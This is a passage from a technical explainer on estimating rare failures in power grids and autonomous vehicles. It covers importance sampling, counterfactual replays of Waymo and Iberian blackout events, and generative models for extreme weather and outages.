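4. Repeat this for the remaining lines, and multiply the five proportions together.

The squared relative errors of the stages add up. If the runs are independent, each stage contributes 0.9/(0.1*N*) to the total, where *N* is the number of runs per stage. An overall relative error of 10% therefore requires 4,500 runs per stage, or 22,500 across the five stages, whereas plain simulation would require about 10 million. Each stage ends in a more serious near miss than the one before, and the simulator provides the probability that one near miss leads to the next, which the log cannot provide.

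The method never changes the probability of a disturbance, which is an advantage in long scenarios. But it needs a simulator that can save a state and restart from it, and a good measure of progress towards failure. The number of lost lines would be a poor measure if nearly all blackouts began in storms and only one saved state in a hundred came from a storm. The first stage might save one such state or none, so the estimate would be far too high in some runs and almost zero in others. For voltage collapse, the margin before the maximum load would be a better measure than the voltage.

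### Training traffic to be dangerous

Ordinary importance sampling fails on a motorway drive because other drivers make thousands of random choices. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with this by changing very few of those choices. The other cars drive as people do in recorded traffic, except when a crash could follow within about a second. At such a moment, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous of these cars will make a hostile move, such as cutting in.

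Suppose a driver would cut in with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the network raises this to 1 in 10. If the car cuts in, the weight for that step is 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If it doesn't, the weight is 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. At every step where the network doesn't change the probabilities, the weight is exactly 1, so thousands of these steps add no variance. A crash counts as the product of the weights along the drive. The network always leaves some probability for the driver's other moves, in their natural proportions, so crashes can still result from moves it didn't make more likely.

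Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of zero for a drive without a crash and a penalty for a crash that grew with the crash's weight. The penalty is therefore largest for crashes that the simulated traffic produces too rarely relative to their real frequency. Reducing the penalty also reduces the variance of the estimate.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on a simpler version of the task because of the curse of rarity. The *dense* version deletes every uncritical step from the training data and joins the critical ones, so that the network learns from the result of a drive only about the decisions that mattered. On a two-lane motorway, this removed 99.78% of the steps. It was also important not to let the network collect its own training data, because when it did, crashes became more frequent during training but the final estimate of the crash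 rate was too low.

Feng and colleagues counted how many drives it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
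| real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

The real car was a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove alone on the tracks and reacted to virtual cars that a computer added to its surroundings, so the crashes were virtual too.

The evidence for accuracy is best on the 400-metre motorway, where the researchers also ran 234 million drives in ordinary traffic. The crash rate in ordinary traffic was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per drive. In the trained traffic it was 3.21 × 10⁻³, about 20,000 times higher, but after weighting it agreed with the ordinary rate. The types of crash and the speeds at impact also agreed. But 234 million drives at the ordinary rate produce only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could not have detected a small bias or the absence of a rare type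 of crash.

The track results are less well supported, because nobody could drive 25 million laps to check them, and 156 laps could easily miss an unusual kind of crash without widening the margin of error. The reductions also don't count the work of training the traffic. That work matters less if the traffic can test more than one car, and Feng and colleagues found that the same traffic, without further training, tested a second driving model about 1,000 times faster than ordinary simulation.

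### A crash rate for Autoware

Members of the same group later built the method into a two-part examination for driving software, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025). In the first part, the "Driver Licensing Test", they tested a newer version of Autoware in 14 set situations, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. Autoware passed 6 of them, and it crashed in all 51 variations in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane.

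The second part, the "Driving Intelligence Test", estimates a crash rate from whole laps of a simulated town. It runs on TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator that the group developed for testing self-driving cars. TeraSim's drivers follow standard models of how people keep their distance and change lanes. Drivers who only followed these models would never crash, so each one also has a small chance of failing to notice other cars, traffic lights or signs for a while. Liu and colleagues adjusted these chances to match five years of crash records from Michigan. The simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. This shows that the adjustment worked, but it isn't an independent test of the simulator, because the same records were used to adjust it and to check it.

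To make crashes more common, the test multiplied the probability of each dangerous move by 3,000, up to a limit of 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. Without the 1% limit, a few types of crash would have dominated the results. Autoware's estimated rate, based on about 3,500 laps that took 936 hours of computing, was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

The laps also exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. At one small roundabout, the car planned a new path around a vehicle that had edged in front of it, then stopped and never moved again. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other, so a fixed list of situations would probably have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after receiving the report. In other laps, the car took its right of way even when other drivers were plainly not going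 to stop.

Autoware's crash rate was easy to estimate because it crashed about once every 330 miles, so 10,000 miles of plain simulation would produce 30 crashes. A car as safe as a human driver would need 10 million miles to produce as many, so the amplification would matter much more for that car.

For such a car, the choice of dangerous moments would also matter more. The test has no access to the software's internals, so it uses a human driver's estimated chance of crashing to predict which moves are dangerous. A situation that people handle easily but the software does not, such as an ordinary car at an odd angle, may not be amplified at all. Crashes in that situation would still count, but they would be as rare in the test as on the road. Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users instead of making it detect them, so the rate excludes every crash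 that would begin with a detection failure.

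## Replaying real events with one thing changed

A crash rate covers every drive a car might make. After a close call, an engineer usually wants to know about one event, such as what would have happened on a particular evening if the dispatcher had not started the town's generator. *Counterfactual simulation* means replaying a recorded event with one thing changed to see what would have followed. It takes three steps:

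1. Infer the hidden conditions of the event, meaning everything that affected the outcome but that no instrument measured.
2. Change one thing, such as an operator's action.
3. Run a model forward from that moment, keeping the hidden conditions as inferred.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl called these steps abduction, action and prediction. An ordinary simulation skips abduction and draws new disturbances at random, so it describes evenings of a certain kind. A replay keeps the disturbances of the actual evening. It directly addresses masking by intervention because it estimates what would have happened that evening without the intervention, which the log does not record.

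The voltage example from the section on feedback shows the calculation. The voltage follows *y*(*t*+1) = *a* *y*(*t*) + *b* *u*(*t*) + *e*(*t*), and the controller sets *u* = −*y*. Suppose the log contains a deviation of 10 volts followed by one of 5 volts. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, the hidden disturbance *e* must have been 5 − 9 + 5 = 1 volt. Without the controller, *u* would have been zero, and with the same *e* the second deviation would have been 9 + 1 = 10 volts.

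With *a* = 1.4 and *b* = 1, the same log implies the same disturbance, but the deviation without the controller would have been 15 volts. We cannot tell from the log which answer is right, so *a* and *b* have to come from physics or a separate test.

### One evening in the town

On the evening shown in this table, the dispatcher ran the generator to keep the inflow at 95 MW. If we ignore line losses, demand equals the inflow plus local generation.

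| Time | Recorded inflow | Recorded generation | Inferred demand | Inflow without the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 90 MW | 0 MW | 90 MW | 90 MW |
| 18:20 | 95 MW | 10 MW | 105 MW | 105 MW |
| 18:40 | 95 MW | 25 MW | 120 MW | 120 MW |
| 19:00 | 95 MW | 15 MW | 110 MW | 110 MW |

In a replay without the generator, nothing breaks. Even at 18:40, each line carries only 60 MW, below its limit of 100 MW. The engineer then runs the replay again, still without the generator, and trips one line at 18:40. The other line now carries all 120 MW, 20% above its limit. If the generator runs as it did in reality and the same line trips, the other line carries 95 MW and the town keeps its supply.

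The dispatcher's action therefore kept the grid secure but made no difference to what customers noticed that evening. The replay also yields three insecure operating points, at inflows of 105, 110 and 120 MW, to train the labelling model.

The town may consume more than the inferred demand, though. If some houses have solar panels, the meters show only what the town consumes beyond its own solar output. The same log could result from 120 MW of consumption with no solar power, or from 140 MW of consumption less 20 MW of solar power. In the second case, if the fault disturbed the voltage enough to switch the panels off, the remaining line would have to carry 140 MW.

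On 4 July 2025, a broken wire in the Czech Republic tripped a 400-kilovolt (kV) line, and a couple of minutes later generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly. Overloads then grew in the transmission grid, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). Replaying that day with only the line outage, and then with only the fall in generation, would show whether either alone was enough to cause the overloads.

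### Crashes that safety drivers prevented

Waymo has tested many of its self-driving cars with a trained operator in the driver's seat, who takes over if a situation looks dangerous. A takeover may prevent a crash that the software would have had. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, all of them at Waymo, replayed the takeovers from 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019:

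1. They gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration before the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data, and simulated where the car would have gone.
2. They checked whether this path overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user.
3. If it did, they replaced that person's recorded path with the response predicted by a model of how people brake and swerve, and checked again.

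They used the software version that was running at the time. A newer version would have done better partly because its developers had already learned from these same takeovers.

More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact, as one would expect, since only a tiny fraction were related to safety. Schwall and colleagues reported the 29 simulated contacts from the rest alongside 18 real ones. One of the real contacts happened during a further 65,000 miles driven without an operator.

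| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 |
| sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| pedestrian or cyclist runs into the car | 1 | 2 |
| reversing | 1 | 1 |
| head-on | 0 | 1 |
| total | 18 | 29 |

Counting only real contacts would have understated the total by a factor of 2.6 and the number on crossing or turning paths by a factor of 15. An operator can brake for a driver who ignores a stop sign, so collisions at junctions almost vanished from the real record. Being hit from behind would have looked like the main danger, because an operator can do little about it. Five of the eight most severe contacts were simulated, including the worst, in which a car turned left across the Waymo vehicle's path.

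These counts depend on the model of human reactions, which gave a single response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive", and acknowledge that drivers' reaction times vary, which can decide whether a contact occurs. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers another 10 metres if its driver reacts half a second later. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests of the simulator's assumptions, and rejects relying on simulation alone to decide when a car is ready.

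### Waymo's software in other people's fatal crashes

None of the 47 contacts was likely to cause a severe injury, so they provide little evidence about fatal crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021, also all at Waymo) replayed fatal crashes between human drivers, with the company's software replacing one driver at a time.

The study began with all 107 fatal crashes recorded in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Excluding cases with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or roads outside the software's range left 72. An outside engineering firm worked out how each vehicle had moved before the impact, without knowing who would use the results or for what. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the *initiator*, whose unexpected move led to the crash, and in 39 it replaced the *responder*, who had to react.

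If the original driver was going 20 mph over the speed limit, the software, which keeps to the limit, would reach the junction later and might miss the other car by luck. Scanlon and colleagues therefore shifted the software's starting point so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. They started the simulation well before the other vehicle came within sensor range and let the software drive normally. The other vehicle never braked or swerved, even if it had done so in the real crash. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

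| Role of the software | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three cases where the outcome was unchanged, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In the four where the collision became less severe, a vehicle turned left across the car's path at the last moment. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in one of these four cases, but only from 48% to 37% in another.

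The perfect score as initiator is limited evidence of safety. Many of the original drivers had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or turned without enough of a gap, and software that follows the rules doesn't normally do these things. The result shows that the software would not have repeated those mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence that it would avoid mistakes people rarely make. Even if the cases were a random sample of such situations, a failure rate of nearly 6% would be consistent with 52 successes, by the rule of three.

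The responder result has a different weakness, because the original drivers are a low standard. The dataset excludes drivers who avoided a fatal crash in a similar situation. To address this, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) added a simulated human driver, called NIEON, as a benchmark in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. In 16 conflicts from the same fatal crashes, Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON reduced it by 84%. NIEON therefore achieved most of the software's improvement on the original drivers, although the risk that remained with the software was less than half the risk that remained with NIEON.

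This comparison covers only emergency reactions. According to Waymo's summary of *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, NIEON inherits the software's behaviour before the conflict begins, so both start from the same position and speed. The 2026 study also reuses the crashes from 2021, which makes it a better comparison but not a test on new events.

### Reconstructing the Iberian blackout

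The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal is a much harder event to replay than a crash between two cars. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation occur. Operators cut exports and reconnect lines, which damps the oscillations but raises voltages. |
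| from 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and voltages rise. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip. |

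The disconnections spread through *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed it in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant with output *P* and power factor *pf* absorbs

*Q* = *P* tan(arccos *pf*).

At a power factor of 0.98, *Q* is about a fifth of *P*. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the 500 MW reduction therefore removed about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) of absorption. The Granada trip removed another 165 megavars. Each loss raised the voltage, which caused protective relays to disconnect more plants.

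The investigators could only estimate some of the hidden conditions. They attributed part of a 317 MW rise in net demand to small rooftop solar systems switching off, but they had to infer this from total flows and manufacturers' data because nobody monitored most of those systems. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel's static models, which calculate where the voltage settles, also reproduced only 3–4 kV of the 16–17 kV rise at Granada. Such models can still show that more absorption would have lowered the voltage, but they can't reliably show how much would have been enough.

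### What the investigators changed

The panel used simulations to test two popular explanations of the blackout. The first was that the grid lacked means of controlling voltage. The simulations supported this, showing that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The second was that the grid lacked *inertia*, the resistance of heavy rotating generators to a change in speed. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that even much higher inertia would not have kept the system synchronised. According to Power Magazine, the generator trips weakened the forces holding Spain in step with France too quickly for more inertia to help.

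These results are useful because the two explanations call for different remedies. Spain could have spent heavily on inertia and had the same blackout.

The panel did not settle every alternative that engineers have raised. In *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note commissioned by two Spanish power companies, the US research institute EPRI asks why operators did not start hydroelectric plants to damp the oscillations. EPRI found no discussion of this option in the panel's first report, which considered only gas plants that would have taken too long to start.

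### A failure outside the usual studies

Power Magazine reports that the automatic defence plans in Spain and Portugal worked as designed but were meant mainly for shortages of generation, which lower the grid's frequency. The plans respond mainly by disconnecting customers. This can raise the grid's voltage further when it is already too high, because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power.

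The usual security studies also left out an important part of the mechanism, the voltage at a plant's relay, which may be on the far side of a transformer. Albustami and Taha point out that the routine check of single outages examines line flows and voltages on the transmission network after the grid has settled. Studies of cascading failures mostly follow overloaded lines. Just before the Granada trip, the 400 kV network there was at 417.9 kV, below the usual European limit of 420 kV. The transformer's fixed setting produced a relatively higher voltage on its 220 kV side, where the relay was. A labelling model given only transmission voltages could have labelled this state secure.

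Full dynamic simulation can reproduce such a cascade only if engineers include the relays and know which events to try. EPRI writes that Spain's grid had already exceeded its voltage limits repeatedly and that overvoltage had often disconnected generators and customers. Replaying those milder events with the relays included and slightly less margin might have revealed the danger.

Albustami and Taha later tried single changes on a synthetic grid with 2,000 nodes, designed to reproduce the mechanism but not to represent Spain. In the main run, the renewable plants gradually reduced their output, and the voltage at the most exposed plant started below its relay's setting by 1% of nominal voltage.

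| Change from the main run | First large plant trips after | Area separates from its neighbours after |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15.2 s | 19.2 s |
| plants keep their output steady | never | never |
| plants adjust reactive power to the voltage | never | never |
| reactive absorption continues after a plant trips | 15.2 s | 55.1 s |
| plants have no overvoltage relays | never | 84.2 s |
| most exposed plant starts 4% below its relay's setting | 79.5 s | 81.7 s |

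"Never" means not within the 100 seconds simulated. Keeping the plants' output steady prevented the collapse, and so did adjusting their reactive power to the voltage, which the panel advises. The other three only delayed the separation, because a growing oscillation eventually split the grid instead. An engineer who checked only the first 20 seconds would have wrongly concluded that all five changes kept the area connected.

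The experiment shows that the mechanism can cause a collapse, but not that Spain's grid would have responded to each change the same way. In an earlier version of the synthetic grid, none of 57 simulations ended in separation. Albustami and Taha then made the grid more like Spain's by changing ten features, including the number of conventional generators online and the strength of the links to neighbouring areas.

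They also developed a faster method that starts from the grid's current state and predicts which single events would make further plants trip. In 318 simulations of the earlier version, it flagged all 77 dangerous events and raised four false alarms. It checks only events on a list prepared in advance, so it misses any others.

### Where replays become unreliable

A replay can go wrong because it keeps other people's actions fixed when they would have reacted to the change. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If a replay lets the car keep slowing but uses the recorded path of the vehicle behind, the two collide, although in reality that driver would probably have slowed too.

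Waymo can handle this with a model of one driver's reaction over a few seconds. The Spanish operators carried out more than 100 manual switching actions on the morning of the blackout, according to EPRI, and many of these were responses to the effects of earlier ones. For example, operators disconnected *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power, because voltages were low during the oscillations, according to ENTSO-E's slides. Only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Removing the oscillations from a replay would also remove the operators' reason for disconnecting the reactors, so a realistic replay would need a model of what the operators would have done instead.

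When hidden conditions are uncertain, investigators should replay the event under a range of them. In the town, an engineer could replay the evening with 0 to 20 MW of rooftop solar and report that the surviving line would have been 20–40% over its limit. Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed each fatal crash only once, largely from police records, and left the uncertainty in those reconstructions for later work. The 82% success rate they reported for the responder role therefore includes no margin of error for wrongly estimated speeds or positions.

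Errors can also grow with time after the change. In the unstable voltage example, an error of 1 volt becomes 29 volts after ten steps without the controller and more than 800 after 20. The error would shrink in a stable system, but engineers often most want to replay events in which small differences grow. This is one reason the replays of Waymo's takeovers cover only a few seconds.

Every replay starts from an event that occurred. If a Waymo operator failed to notice a danger and the car got through by luck, there was no takeover to replay. Human crashes also reveal little about failures that only software has. Autoware's tendency to stop permanently at a small roundabout, for example, would probably not have appeared in replays of the Chandler crashes.

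## Generating failures with models trained on data that lack them

A replay needs a recorded event to start from. A *generative model* learns from many examples and produces new ones that resemble them, such as new storms or road scenes. Because it learns the distribution of its examples, a model trained on the log of a well-run grid learns *q*(*x*), the density of states that got past the filters, rather than *p*(*x*), the density of states that would arise without the filters. The town's dispatcher holds the inflow at 95 MW, so the model could produce thousands of new evenings, nearly all with an inflow of 95 MW or less.

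Drawing more samples from a model does not make up for failures missing from its training data. Chang and Sapsis trained a generative model on half a year of daily rainfall maps for a region stretching from Oklahoma to Georgia, then used it to generate 25 years' worth of daily maps, in which extreme rainfall was too rare. Models they trained on 2.5, 10 and 25 years of maps produced extreme rainfall more often, because those records contained more of it.

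Models that predict video from a car's cameras have a similar gap. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the drivers who record the training data resolve most conflicts before they escalate. A model trained on their drives learns what follows a dangerous situation only from cases that ended well. Existing models are poor at predicting how a collision unfolds.

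Somebody therefore has to supply the missing information about failure, and any error in that information ends up in the generated failures.

### When a diffusion model can extend its data

Under some conditions, a generative model can produce events more extreme than any in its training data. Stamatelopoulos and Sapsis (2025), in *Can diffusion models capture extreme event statistics?*, studied this for *diffusion models*, the type behind many image generators. The training program takes an example *v*₀ and mixes it with random noise *ε* in increasing amounts:

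*vᵢ* = √*aᵢ* *v*₀ + √(1 − *aᵢ*) *ε*,

where *aᵢ* falls from nearly 1 towards 0 over many steps. A neural network learns to estimate *ε* from *vᵢ*. To generate a new example, the model starts with pure noise and removes the estimated noise a little at a time.

Stamatelopoulos and Sapsis proposed that a model can produce new extremes if the extreme examples lie in the interior of the data, where it can interpolate between examples, but will fail if they lie at the edge, where it has to extrapolate.

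To find out whether an example lies in the interior of the data or at its edge, their program looks for the nearby example with the most neighbours, which shows the direction in which most of the data lies. It then divides the number of neighbours on that side by the number on the other side. The ratio is close to 1 in the interior and much larger at the edge.

| Data | Where the extremes lie | Training examples | Result |
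|---|---|---|---|
| random points in a 2,000-dimensional ball | at the edge | 15,000 | missed the extremes |
| simulated water waves | mostly in the interior | about 3,700 | extended the range of extremes two- to threefold |
| speeds of particles in a turbulent fluid | 46–70% or more in the interior | about 98,000 | extended the range of extremes |

An extreme wave can be in the interior of the training data because it forms when ordinary waves happen to line up, and the data contain many ordinary waves in other arrangements.

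The results fit the proposal, but three datasets cannot establish a general rule. In the wave test, the model reproduced the shape of the distribution's tail but not the actual probabilities. The method also needs some extremes in the training data to locate them, so it cannot work on a log that has none.

Because of the dispatcher, the inflows in the town's log stop at 95 MW, so a diffusion model trained on it would probably fail to generate evenings when the inflow reaches 120 MW. It might do better at generating a line outage that coincides with a jump in demand, if the log contains many examples of each separately.

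### Prescribing how often extremes occur

Chang and Sapsis's η-learning is for cases where the training data contain no extremes but somebody has an idea of how often they occur. It works as follows:

1. Choose an input *x* that is available for many cases. In their rainfall experiment, this was a coarse map of 8 by 16 points.
2. Choose the state *u* that the model should produce from it, here a detailed map of 80 by 160 points.
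3. Choose a single number *g*(*u*) that measures how extreme a state is, here the highest rainfall anywhere on the map.
4. Specify a distribution *ν*₀ that *g* should follow.
5. Train a neural network *φ* on the available pairs of *x* and *u* in the usual way.
6. Continue training it to minimise

(1/*n*) ∑ |*φ*(*xᵢ*) − *uᵢ*|² + *λ* *W*₁(distribution of *g*(*φ*(*x*)), *ν*₀).

The first term is the ordinary prediction error on the *n* pairs. The second term, weighted by *λ*, is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted extremes and the assumed ones. The second term covers all the inputs, including those with no known state. The ordinary training in step 5 has to come first because an untrained network's predictions don't indicate which inputs should lead to extremes.

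The distance is easy to calculate for a single number. Suppose a model predicts all the line flows in a grid from the weather, and *g* is the highest flow. The model's four highest values in a year are 96, 97, 98 and 99 MW, but the assumed distribution puts them at 100, 105, 110 and 125 MW. The gaps for these four values are 4, 8, 12 and 26 MW, an average of 12.5 MW. Training reduces this average by raising the predicted flows on those days. But the assumed distribution doesn't indicate whether the extra flow should come from a cold evening or a failed generator.

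For the rainfall experiment, Chang and Sapsis used 180 pairs of maps from the first half of 1999, plus coarse maps for all 9,044 days from 1999 to 2023. An ordinary network trained on the 180 pairs missed the most extreme rainfall entirely. η-learning produced a distribution of the highest rainfall that closely matched the true one.

According to an article from MIT, where Chang and Sapsis work, the method does not need information about earlier extreme events (Chu, 2026, *Generating scenarios for extreme events, without extreme data*). This is true of the detailed maps used for training, but Chang and Sapsis calculated *ν*₀ from the detailed maps of all 25 years, so the network did receive information about how heavy the heaviest rain was and how often it fell. A user with only half a year of detailed records would have to get this information from theory, another dataset or an assumption.

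Matching the distribution made the individual maps less accurate. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that counts large errors more heavily.

| Days | Ordinary network | η-learning | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 9,044 days | 2.88 | 3.11 | 8.1% |
| the 70% with the lowest maximum | 1.74 | 1.85 | 6.2% |
| the 5% with the highest maximum | 6.47 | 7.13 | 10.2% |
| the 1% with the highest maximum | 7.90 | 8.63 | 9.2% |

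The error grew most on the days with the heaviest rain, which the method is meant to improve, because *ν*₀ specifies how often extreme rainfall occurs but not when or where. In one example, the network generated an extreme on a day that had none. A map with a cloudburst in the wrong place has a larger error than a map with no cloudburst, because it is wrong both where the cloudburst occurred and where the map puts it.

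The predicted location of a missing peak can be uncertain. Chang and Sapsis used η-learning to train 20 networks, from different random starting values, for the surface with a missing peak on which the ordinary network had failed. Each network's highest point was typically about 4 units from the average location across the networks, more than the 2.9 units between the true peak and the centre of the surface.

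The method is therefore better suited to planning than to forecasting. Chu describes a planner who asks what a once-in-a-century storm could look like and gets thousands of possible maps. The maps don't predict which storm will come, but a grid operator could use them to find substations that would flood in many of the storms.

Chang and Sapsis also tested what happens when *ν*₀ is wrong. They made the assumed extremes too mild or too severe by varying amounts, and the generated extremes changed accordingly. The root-mean-square error rose by 20.6% from the mildest assumption to the most severe. It was smallest under the mildest assumption, even though a less mild one was only half as far from the truth, so an engineer can't find the right distribution by choosing the one with the smallest error.

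### Learning about large outages from small ones

Many small failures can sometimes provide information about large ones. Dobson argues that large blackouts are too rare to train AI models on and proposes making up the shortage with synthetic data. In *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*, Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2024) built a synthetic data generator from the Bonneville outage records and 12 years of similar records from New York.

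In these records, the number of lines in a group that went out in the same minute roughly follows a *Zipf distribution*, in which the probability of losing *k* lines is

*P*(*k*) = *k*^(−*s*) / *ζ*(*s*),

where *ζ*(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For Bonneville, *s* is 4.09, so doubling the number of lines makes a group about 17 times less likely. This is a much slower decline than if each further line multiplied the probability by a constant factor.

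The generator works in four steps:

1. Choose a first line at random.
2. Draw the total number of lines from the Zipf distribution.
3. Attach the second line to either end of the first. Attach each later line to an outer end of the group with a probability of 11%, and otherwise to a point where lines in the group already meet. If the network has no suitable line in one of these places, use the other.
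4. If a line in the group has a parallel circuit, take that out too with a probability of 7%.

The 11% figure is for Bonneville. In New York it is 45%, so outages there form chains more often. Bonneville's larger outages tend to spread out from one substation instead.

The last step matters for the town because its two lines run in parallel. The 1 in 100 million chance of losing both in the same half hour was based on the assumption that the lines trip independently. If they behaved like Bonneville's parallel circuits, the chance would be about 1 in 76,000.

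To check the generator, Dobson and colleagues produced 1,000 sets of outages for each network, each as large as the real record. A statistical test could not distinguish 97% of the Bonneville sets and 69% of the New York sets from the record. But single-line outages make up 93% of both records, so the test is mainly about small outages. The fit is less good for larger ones:

| Lines lost | Bonneville record | Expected from the Zipf distribution |
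|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,002 | 10,997 |
| 2 | 607 | 645 |
| 3 or more | 227 | 194 |

The distribution underestimates the number of outages of three or more lines by about 15%. Its estimate of how often very large outages occur depends heavily on *s*. If *s* is 4.09, Bonneville should lose 20 or more connected lines in the same minute about once in 50 years. If *s* is 3.8, that would happen about once in 20 years, and 19 years of records are too few to determine which value is right.

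The generator also assumes that outages spread the same way everywhere in the network. Dobson and colleagues consider this reasonable for a grid that one organisation designs and maintains. The assumption lets the generator simulate a large outage where none has occurred, but it would understate the risk at a substation with unusually poor protection.

The generated outages cover only the first minute of a possible blackout. To find out whether customers would lose power, an engineer has to feed them into a simulator that calculates the resulting flows and voltages. The model generates only line outages, so it would not produce a cascade of power plant trips like the Iberian one.

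### Storms paired with the damage they cause

A model that forecasts power cuts needs examples of storms paired with the damage they did. *Addressing the data imbalance issue in machine learning modeling*, which reported the 39% reduction in forecast error, generates such pairs. A neural network compresses each recorded storm, described by 19 weather variables, into a shorter code. A diffusion model then generates new codes for a chosen level of damage, and a decoder turns them into weather maps. A filter removes storms that are physically inconsistent or too unlike the real ones.

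The diffusion model learns about damage from the few severe storms on record and generates variations on them, so the damage it generates for stronger storms may be unreliable. Suppose a region's power poles withstand winds of up to 150 km/h, and its strongest recorded storm reached 120 km/h. The model might generate a 170 km/h storm with only slightly more damage than the recorded one, although in reality the poles would start to snap. Rejecting storms that look too unlike the record reduces this risk, but it also removes the unprecedented storms that are most needed.

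The benefit is hard to judge from the published percentages. Besides the 39%, the researchers report that the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency rose by more than 200%. This score is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always predicting the average, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 would be a 200% increase.

If records from one storm are in both the training and the test data, a model can do well by recognising the storm. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (2026) avoided this by keeping each outage event entirely out of the training data before testing on it. None of the models was then meaningfully better than a very simple baseline at predicting the number of customers without power. For the percentage of customers, they consistently beat the baseline only for hurricanes. Models trained on synthetic storms need the same kind of test before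 anyone can conclude that the synthetic storms help predict outages in a new storm.

Another generator, StormGen, was trained without the most severe storms in its data. According to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), it still produced storms as long and intense as the withheld ones, including some on the scale of Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. It reproduced more of the severe storms than an older method that only moves recorded storms to new places, because StormGen can also change how a storm develops.

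StormGen generated a storm on Harvey's scale with help from the user, who supplies the first part of the rainfall and requests the storm's characteristics. The request plays much the same role as *ν*₀ in η-learning, and somebody has to know that such a storm is possible. StormGen's storms also tend to be longer and wetter than real ones. An engineer who used them to decide how high to build a substation's flood wall would probably build it too high, which is safer than building it too low but costs more.

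Sun and colleagues suggest using a physics-based model to generate examples of weather more extreme than any on record worldwide. Rare-event algorithms, such as multilevel splitting, would steer the physics-based model towards extremes, and an AI weather model would be retrained on the results. The AI model could in turn speed up the search. The information about extremes would come from physical equations, as it does when engineers use a simulator to sample a grid's insecure states.

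### Video models and rare road scenes

The world's videos contain many strange events that are rare in a company's own driving records. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that can produce events such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant (Waymo, 2026). It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes.

According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, most companies train driving simulation models only on their own driving data. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos, and further training taught it to produce the lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) of Waymo's cars as well as camera images. The model can therefore simulate scenes no Waymo car has recorded, such as a flooded residential area or snow on a road lined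 with palm trees.

Ordinary video shows what a flooded street looks like, but not what lidar would measure there. The model has to infer that from what it learned on other roads. If real floodwater reflects laser pulses differently from the simulated water, the driving software could pass the simulated test and still misjudge a real flood. Video is also a poor guide to how often an event happens, because people are more likely to film and share a tornado than an uneventful drive.

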